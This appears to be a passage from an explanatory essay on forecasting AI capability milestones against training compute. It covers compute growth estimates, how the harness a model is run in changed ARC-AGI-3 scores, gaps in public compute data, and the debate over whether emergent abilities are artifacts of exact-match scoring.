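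Even with the lower figure, the rule fails if games include StarCraft and Dota, which Besiroglu himself named. OpenAI Five used about a fifth of GPT-3's compute and AlphaStar about a third, so language arrived at less than ten times the compute of either game. The database entries for these two systems may include computation that the AlphaGo Zero entry leaves out. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov estimated AlphaStar's compute at 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP from the number of chips, their speed and the 44 days they ran, which is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's figure. If the database uses hardware time for one game and learning steps for another, it is a poor basis for measuring the compute gap between them.

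### How fast training compute has grown

The uncertainty about AlphaGo Zero also affected early estimates of the growth rate, because one very high point makes growth look faster before it and slower after it. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, with AlphaGo Zero near the end of the trend line. Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years for the years after AlphaGo Zero.

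Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, tried to sort this out with 123 systems going back to 1952. Besiroglu was one of the authors. They divided the history into three eras:

- Before deep learning, up to about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved.
- In the deep learning era, from about 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months.
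- In the large-scale era, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015, a separate group of very large models appeared about two orders of magnitude above the rest. Their compute doubled every 9.9 months, while ordinary models continued at the earlier pace.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries are imprecise. They found no clear break where deep learning began, and they chose the models in the large-scale group by intuition before finding a statistical rule to justify the choice. The jump in late 2015 still matters for counting unlocks. They attribute it to large companies with bigger budgets, so part of the gap in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo came from a sudden willingness to spend.

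With three times as much data, Epoch AI later found steadier growth. The training compute of the ten largest models at any time grew 5.3 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, slowing to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from these figures because most of their compute had gone into simulating games. Including both lowers the rate after about 2018 to 3.3 times a year. As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at four to five times a year. This gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the date of GPT-4's release, a range that contains its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

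The next table converts each rate into the time needed for three orders of magnitude.

| Estimate | Period | Growth | Years for three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 2012–2018 | doubling in 3.4 months | 2.8 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 2010–2022 | doubling in 5.7 months | 4.7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 2015–2022 | doubling in 9.9 months | 8.2 |
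| Epoch AI, ten largest models | 2010–2024 | 5.3 times a year | 4.1 |
| Epoch AI, ten largest models | after 2018 | 4.2 times a year | 4.8 |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 times a year | 4.3 |

Only the 2018 estimate has compute growing by three orders of magnitude in three years, and the paper Besiroglu wrote with Sevilla had already found slower growth. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3. On Epoch AI's current figures, compute doubled about every 4.8 months between those two models.

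The average also obscures a period when language models were catching up with the largest training runs. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018. Less than two years later, GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much, while the largest run of any kind grew only about 36-fold. Language models' training compute grew so fast because it had started far below what developers could already use. Epoch AI dates the end of this catch-up to about the middle of 2020. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, training compute grew by more than four orders of magnitude, which by Besiroglu's rule should have brought at least one whole unlock beyond language.

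As of 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 200,000 chips. Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10²⁶, and GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10²⁶, are the next largest, both from February 2025. Larger runs have very probably taken place since. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, ten orders of magnitude above AlexNet. Spending on compute gives some indirect support for continued growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But that money also pays for running models for customers, so it doesn't show how large any single training run was.

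### One unlock per three orders of magnitude?

Here are the gaps between unlocks, in orders of magnitude, under five ways of dating them.

| Events | Start to games | Games to language | Language to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration: DQN, GPT-2, Minerva | −2.2 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Expert level: AlphaGo against Lee, GPT-4, Olympiad golds | 3.6 | 4.0 | unknown |
| Wide use: none, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 0.2 |
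| Best fit: AlphaGo against Fan, GPT-3, o1-preview | 2.9 | 2.9 | unknown |
| Largest known run when AlphaGo beat Lee and when GPT-3 and o1-preview came out | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The best fit is very close. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used about 800 times AlexNet's training compute, and GPT-3 used about 800 times AlphaGo's. Another factor of 800 gives 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-4.5. These three models would naturally suggest one unlock per three orders of magnitude, and Besiroglu may well have been thinking of something like them. But GPT-4.5 wasn't the model that brought reasoning, and it came out five months after o1-preview. The other two events fit this well partly because there are half a dozen candidates to choose from for each.

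The pattern fits much worse if we use the same criterion for every capability. If we use first demonstrations, the first gap is negative and the second is nearly twice as large as the pattern requires. If we use expert performance, the first two gaps are somewhat too large. The third would be small if the Olympiad models took no more compute than Grok 4, because reasoning would then have come at most 1.4 orders of magnitude of compute after GPT-4. If we require wide use, there is no entry for games, and R1 took only about 1.5 times as much compute as GPT-3.5.

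Because there is no compute figure for o1, the last row of the table uses the largest known training run at each date, whoever trained it. This changes the starting point slightly, because a language model that Google described in 2007 had used three times as much compute as AlexNet. The largest known run was AlphaGo in March 2016, GPT-3 in May 2020 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP) in September 2024. By this measure, there was one unlock per 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute, at fairly even intervals. This is probably the most defensible reading of Besiroglu's claim.

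It also reduces the claim to little more than a statement about dates. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was not a reasoning model, so its compute is no evidence of what reasoning requires. The largest run grows every year whether or not an unlock occurs, so any events spaced evenly in time will also look evenly spaced in compute. Counting from AlexNet, these three came 3.5, 4.2 and 4.3 years apart.

Researchers' choices about how to spend compute also matter. According to CSET, the larger models of the mid-2010s played games such as Atari and Go, and attention moved to language after the invention of the transformer. GPT-2 needed no more compute than the 2016 version of AlphaGo, so compute alone cannot explain why fluent text came three years later. Researchers first had to invent the transformer and then decide to train large ones on text.

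### Total compute or added compute?

It is hard to give a training compute figure for reasoning, even when the data are public. Reasoning came from post-training, so the figure could cover all of the model's training or only the post-training.

Patel put that step at about 1% of the total for both chat and reasoning. Epoch AI's figures for three pairs of models allow a rough check. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that follows instructions, with about 3% more compute. Google turned PaLM into Minerva with about 8% more. DeepSeek turned V3 (3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) into R1 (4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP) with 18% more. These percentages come from rounded numbers, and the one for InstructGPT could be anywhere from almost nothing to 6%. Still, Patel's figure looks too low for reasoning, though his general point still holds.

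The step from V3 to R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is small compared with pretraining but twice the compute used to train GPT-3 and more than a million times that used to train AlexNet. Reasoning sits 0.3 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 by added compute and 1.1 orders above it by total compute, both far less than three orders.

Besiroglu replied to Patel that the step took little compute only because of everything built before it, which is an argument for counting the total compute. His example of a team attempting the step in 2015 is sound. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 modern chips. A top graphics card of 2015 could do about 6 × 10¹² operations per second, and at a third of that speed, V3's pretraining alone would have taken more than 50,000 card-years.

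This is a convincing answer to the claim that the next ability must take little compute because the last step to reasoning did. It is a weaker defence of the rate per order of magnitude, because language and reasoning share the same pretraining. Their totals include most of the same computation, so they can't be used to separate the two abilities. If agency turns out to be another modest addition, as Besiroglu thought it might look in hindsight, its total will mostly reflect the size of the base model that developers happen to be using that year.

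Reasoning models also seem to need less total compute than the first ones suggest. EXAONE Deep 32B, a reasoning model that the Korean company LG released in March 2025, took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, half as much as GPT-3.5. PaLM had passed that level in April 2022, more than two years before o1-preview. The same amount of compute could produce a more capable model in 2025 than in 2022, because training methods and data had improved and LG could follow an approach that others had already shown to work. A count of raw FLOP leaves out these gains in effective compute and knowledge.

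## How far does an unlock's date depend on how systems are tested?

Forecasters who agree on the ability, the required score and the model can still date an unlock differently, because a model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests of general intelligence, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games in two setups. The model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

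The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games that come without rules or instructions. It resembles Erdil's test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The best score rose from under 1% to 100% within eight months, and during that time ARC Prize and others tested some of the same models in several ways.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes each game as a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid. On each turn the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would give no advantage.

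The AI's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes to complete it. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try each game once, without practice, and took roughly the median action count of those who completed the level. It divides that baseline by the AI's action count and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI gets 25% for the level. An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize stops the AI at five times the human count, so a completed level scores at least about 4%.

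Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an AI that fails only the last level can get at most 67%. The final score is the average over all games.

A score of 25% could therefore mean that a model finished a quarter of the games as efficiently as people did, or that it finished all of them using twice as many actions as people did. In the second case, the model could quadruple its score without completing any more levels.

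A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also requires more than matching a typical person. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two testers solved each one. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* total 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48%. A forecaster would therefore set the bar near 48% for AI to match a typical member of the public, but at 100% for it to match the baseline on every level.

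In April 2026, ARC Prize changed its baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player. Under the old baseline, one lucky run could set a standard that was hard to meet. The change, along with a more generous cap on credit for beating the baseline, raised scores by about half a percentage point, as much as the best model had scored at launch.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

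ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It bases official scores for commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, only on a separate set of 55 semi-private games. It keeps another 55 fully private for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best of these scores, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), although the foundation had time to test it at only one reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

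This sequence may miss an earlier step. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 a month before GPT-5.6 but has no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. Fable 5 scored 89.2% on the previous version of the benchmark, close to GPT-5.6's 92.5%, so it might have done well on ARC-AGI-3 too.

The scores from 0.50% to 62.7% all come from ARC Prize's official setup, which it now calls the Standard harness. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves, from a "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

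Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the foundation's figures of 4 December for both harnesses.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The table takes Fable 5.2's second score from ARC Prize's results page, which does not list the harness, but it is almost certainly not the Standard one. The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead in the other harness.

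### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI had found a large harness effect before GPT-6 came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an investigation into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

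OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises older material. With no change to the model itself, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

Neither figure can be compared directly with Sol's official 7.8%, which came from the semi-private games. In the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones, so public scores need a considerable discount before the two are compared.

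The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its setup by saying that a standard method without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The foundation also had an experimental reason to distrust harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build some using only three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses contain their designers' own strategies and don't carry over reliably to new games.

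OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no strategy for playing anything. OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from both harnesses for this benchmark.

The detailed results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that memory was the main problem. In the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the Provider Adapter, its scores stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range of effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning apparently needs little new reasoning for each move. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

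Astra was much better than Sol even when the two harnesses are not mixed, so the harness does not explain away the rise from July to September. As TNW observed, many reports mixed them by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness alone, the gain is 55 points. With reasoning retained for both models, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones, a gain of at least 61 points.

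### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Other developers raised GPT-5.6's score much further than OpenAI had. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, announced on 25 August that an agent running on the model had won all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler harness that writes every move and its result to a log file, which the agent reads when planning. The agent retrieved only the relevant parts of the log, so it used between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens as more specialised harnesses with similar scores.

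Researchers have little choice but to use the public games. *Schema* (2026), which presents one of those specialised harnesses, notes that ARC Prize does not release the other 110 for general academic use. But anyone who builds a harness for the public games can study them first. ARC Prize demonstrated the problem by releasing a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Its staff do not normally check results on public games, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes scores on public sets as self-reported. Bedi's result has an official scorecard, which supports the score but cannot show how much knowledge of the games shaped the agent's design.

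In another of Bedi's results, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. Passing on knowledge this way is useful, and people do it constantly, but with the manuals, the games were no longer unfamiliar to Gemini.

Even the format of the games matters. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The versions were not exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and five public games are a small and probably easy sample. Still, the result suggests that by early 2026 models could already discover rules by experiment, and that some of their difficulty with the original games came from the grids.

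ARC Prize had argued in its launch paper that models were not held back by difficulty reading the grids, citing the game on which Opus 4.6 reached 97.1%. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the Duke harness let the model process the grids with Python code and so may have avoided the weakness that *DiG-bench* points to.

### Does the unlock belong to the model or the whole system?

If ARC-AGI-3 is the test, an unlock's date depends on the games, the harness, the score required, and whether the unlock is dated to the model's release or to the test run.

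| Rule | First date |
|---|---|
| At least 99% on public games in any harness, dated by the model's release | July 2026 (GPT-5.6) |
| The same, dated by the run | August 2026 (GPT-5.6 in Bedi's agent) |
| At least 50% on semi-private games, Standard harness | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| At least 99% on semi-private games, Provider Adapter | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| At least 99% on semi-private games, Standard harness | not reached by 4 December 2026 |

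ARC Prize argued in its launch paper for crediting only the model. Human test-takers get no special tools or briefing, and the foundation thinks a generally intelligent AI should not need them either. If a harness contains human insight into the task, the score partly measures that insight.

The case for crediting the whole system is that nobody uses a model without a harness. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* treats an agent as a model combined with a harness, and says the agent's behaviour depends on tools, memory and feedback. OpenAI trained its models to build on their earlier reasoning, so a test that deletes this reasoning after every move removes something the models learned to rely on, while the people in the testing centre kept their memories between moves.

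The best rule for a catalog is probably to allow any general-purpose harness but require games that its builders have not seen. Under that rule, the unlock dates to September 2026, though that is the date of only one test. ARC Prize called Astra's result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but it declined to call the model AGI because the games, unlike most real work, have fixed rules and definite endings.

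Apart from the bar that no model has reached, these dates are only two months apart, which hardly matters if unlocks come every three years. The choice between crediting systems and crediting models makes a much bigger difference for reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, chain of thought began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally and sold it as a model, o1. A forecaster who credits systems could date reasoning to 2022, when researchers showed that writing out steps improved the answers, while one who credits models would date it to o1's release in September 2024. ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to keep moving into models in this way, which would keep shifting the boundary between the two.

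Differences in testing weaken the link between unlocks and training compute more than they weaken the dates. GPT-5.6 had the same training compute however well it scored on the public games, and Astra's was the same at 62.7% and 99.9%. If a harness turns failure into success, the compute figure for that unlock is only the training compute of whichever model the testers ran in it.

Much smaller models can also do well. Halfway through the 2026 competition, ARC Prize (2026) gave first place to Tufa Labs, whose entry was a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that the same team won the final round with 72.6%, using a system that can run offline. This score can't be fairly compared with a general-purpose model's, because contestants may design their entries specifically for these games and are tested on a different hidden set. It does show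 that much of the score could be achieved without the largest training runs.

### What a new version of a test does to the record

Each of the three versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark suggests a different date for when AI systems became able to reason about unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 had made a large advance on the first version in December 2024. A harder second version was released three months later. ARC Prize (2025) found that, nine months after that release, the best commercial model had reached only 37.6% and the best system built around a model had reached 54%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the second version but only 7.8% on the third.

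The versions could reasonably be listed separately because each tests somewhat different abilities. The first two present still images, and the third requires exploration. But the foundation replaces its tests because models have caught up with them, and it calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". It plans a fourth version for early 2027. Counting an unlock each time models beat a version would give about one a year recently, but that rate would depend a good deal on the foundation's release schedule.

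Keeping the old versions would cause a different problem, because scores on an old test can rise when developers have trained on material like it, whether or not they meant to. While testing Gemini 3 on the second version, ARC Prize noticed that the model correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained many similar puzzles.

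A forecaster can join results from two versions of a test by running the same systems on both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this with the time horizons published by METR, an independent evaluator. A system's time horizon here is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Across the seven systems with results from both versions of METR's test, each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Joining the two series without correcting for this difference would make progress seem to speed up at the join.

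The size of that correction is uncertain because it was estimated from only seven systems. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 systems. He also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between six systems were about 31% larger on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points, but almost the same on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

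### How many systems have both a compute figure and a time horizon?

Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach particular milestones, but found that the public data could not support his planned analysis. He published an audit of the data instead, with a cut-off of 12 August 2026. It covers 62 systems, 35 of them open-weight (anyone can download them) and 27 closed. The compute figures come mainly from Epoch AI.

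| | Compute and horizon | Compute only | Horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR. Every open-weight system has a compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

These missing figures are more damaging than random gaps would be, because the systems that remain may not resemble the rest. Developers of closed models have stopped publishing the figures, and they make most of the models that first show a new ability. The seven complete cases also cluster in one period. Costa could draw a line through them, but he warns that it would not show whether compute, better algorithms, data or a change in testing had caused the improvement.

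The capability figures have their own weakness because 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa measures this concentration by adding up the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542. Dividing 1 by that number gives 1.85, so the record is about as varied as if fewer than two sources had contributed equally. The 52 measurements share tasks and methods, so a flaw in either could affect them all. Costa does not blame METR, but he thinks other organisations should run long-term programmes that overlap with METR's.

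These percentages describe a selected sample. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records he needed for his original forecast, and he lists four that he left out. A different selection could easily have changed the 73% or included more systems with both numbers. He also had only public evidence, so developers may be able to link compute to ability in private. But the lack of compute figures for recent closed models doesn't depend on his selection, since Epoch AI's database has the same gap.

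Compute figures for the early unlocks can be disputed, as with AlphaGo Zero, but for reasoning and later unlocks there are usually no figures. Claims that the abilities of 2026 arrived early, or on schedule after another thousandfold increase in compute, therefore rely on an assumption about how fast compute grew.

Testing open-weight models would fill part of the gap, because estimates of their training compute already exist. Costa recommends measuring a fixed group of them repeatedly. If the testers also kept the harness constant, they could see how ability changes with training compute. The open-weight models would still be a few months behind the closed models in which new abilities tend to appear first.

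## Do abilities appear suddenly as models get larger?

In the early 2020s, several research teams trained language models of different sizes, changing little else, and gave them the same tests. On some tests, the small and medium models did no better than guessing, while the largest did well. Researchers have argued ever since about whether abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. If they do, forecasters can look for the amount of compute at which each ability appears. But if abilities grow smoothly, the date of an unlock only marks when someone decided the score was good enough.

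### The thresholds of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected these results and gave the pattern its standard definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. On a graph of score against training compute, the line stays near chance up to a critical point and then climbs well above chance. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

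Most of the evidence came from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The testers used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before a new question, with no further training. Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it helped only models above a certain size. The table gives some of their thresholds. A model's parameters are the connection strengths that training adjusts.

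| Task or technique | First model to show it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out steps helps with 8-digit addition | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher, 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Writing out steps helps with mathematical word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
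| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, telling whether a word is used in the same sense twice | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows how hard these abilities were to predict. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at Word in Context. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. PaLM later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the proposed changes.

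The compute figures are approximate. Wei and colleagues list 22 of them, and about half are the compute of the largest model in its family. The second-largest GPT-3 used a thirteenth as much compute as the largest, so the true threshold for MMLU could lie anywhere between the two. Thresholds also differ between families. LaMDA needed about 10²³ FLOP for the arithmetic that GPT-3 began to do at 2 × 10²². On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA, trained with more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason, and they say that the scale at which an ability emerges is not a fixed property of the ability.

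A model can also cross a threshold without doing the task well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the scores for three-digit addition as 1% at six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at the 13-billion-parameter model, which still got 92% of the sums wrong.

### How exact-match scoring makes a jump

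In 2023 the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had been improving smoothly all along and that the scoring hid this.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" starts from the loss per token, which falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, it uses a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The chance p of getting a given token right is e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the scorer accepts only an exact match. The model must then get every token right, and if its errors are independent, the chance of that is p^L.

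For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about ten percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49 points, even though the per-token improvement is smaller. Someone who saw only the middle column would think the model had suddenly learned the task, but the right-hand column falls steadily.

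Small test sets make the effect worse. A model with a 0.6% chance of success on each question will, more often than not, get none right on a test of 100 questions. It then scores zero, the same as a much worse model, so the early part of the curve looks flat even where the underlying success rate is rising.

The three-digit sums are a good check. If each answer has four digits, the fourth root of a model's score gives its chance of getting a digit right. That chance is roughly 32% for the six-billion-parameter model, 53% for the 13-billion model and 95% for the 175-billion model. It rises by about 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and 11 between the last two. The exact-match score rose from 8% to 80% between the last two models, while progress on single digits was, if anything, slowing down.

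This calculation is rough, because about half of such sums have three digits and, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors are not independent. Some sums are harder than others, so a model's mistakes cluster in the harder ones, and it gets more whole answers right than the formula predicts from its average accuracy per token. The curve has the same shape despite these inaccuracies.

### What happened when the scoring changed

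Schaeffer and colleagues then tested real models, giving four sizes of GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT two kinds of problem, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved steadily instead. With enough additional test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

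They then searched BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed emergent abilities, for curves in which most of the total gain came in a single step between neighbouring model sizes. They found such curves under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grading gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and no credit otherwise. With two options, a model whose probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit.

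The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics, most jumps of any kind will appear under them. A better test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues took the tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth.

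Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in vision models, which they chose because they knew of no abrupt changes there. One set of small networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the pictures whose error fell below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Another set learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters improved gradually, but giving credit only for getting several in a row right produced a jump. The researchers did the same with handwritten digits.

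The vision experiments prove that all-or-nothing scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps in language models. The rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA results cover only some of those jumps. PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were closed to outsiders at the time, so the researchers could not rescore them. Their paper says that it does not rule out emergent abilities and claims only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

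Wei and colleagues had already made much of this argument in 2022. They warned that exact-match scoring could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They also measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought the metric was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where an answer does not consist of many steps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading is all-or-nothing too. Still, a smooth loss curve had not let anyone predict when the score would start rising sharply.

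### When only a perfect answer counts

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion. It compares a model with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height nears one metre. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who needs the athlete to clear the hurdle cares about the second.

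Many useful tasks have a hurdle of this kind. One wrong digit makes the answer to a sum wrong. Long chains of reasoning are especially fragile, because one bad step can make everything after it wrong. If a job takes 100 steps and each must be right, a model that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes the job 37% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99.9% finishes it 90% of the time. This improvement would hardly show on a graph of per-step accuracy, but it turns an unreliable assistant into a fairly reliable one. This matters for agency, which depends on long chains of actions. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, though, so this calculation exaggerates how fragile they are.

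A forecaster could still avoid surprise by tracking the quantity that improves smoothly and working out when it will reach the level the task requires, but it can be hard to know which quantity to track. For addition the choice is easy, because the correct digits are known. Programming is harder. Two correct programs may share little text, while a wrong one may differ from a correct one by a single character, so counting wrong tokens reveals little. According to Windows on Theory, we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Even an exact forecast of a model's loss might then not tell us which tasks it will be able to do that a model trained on a tenth of the compute cannot.

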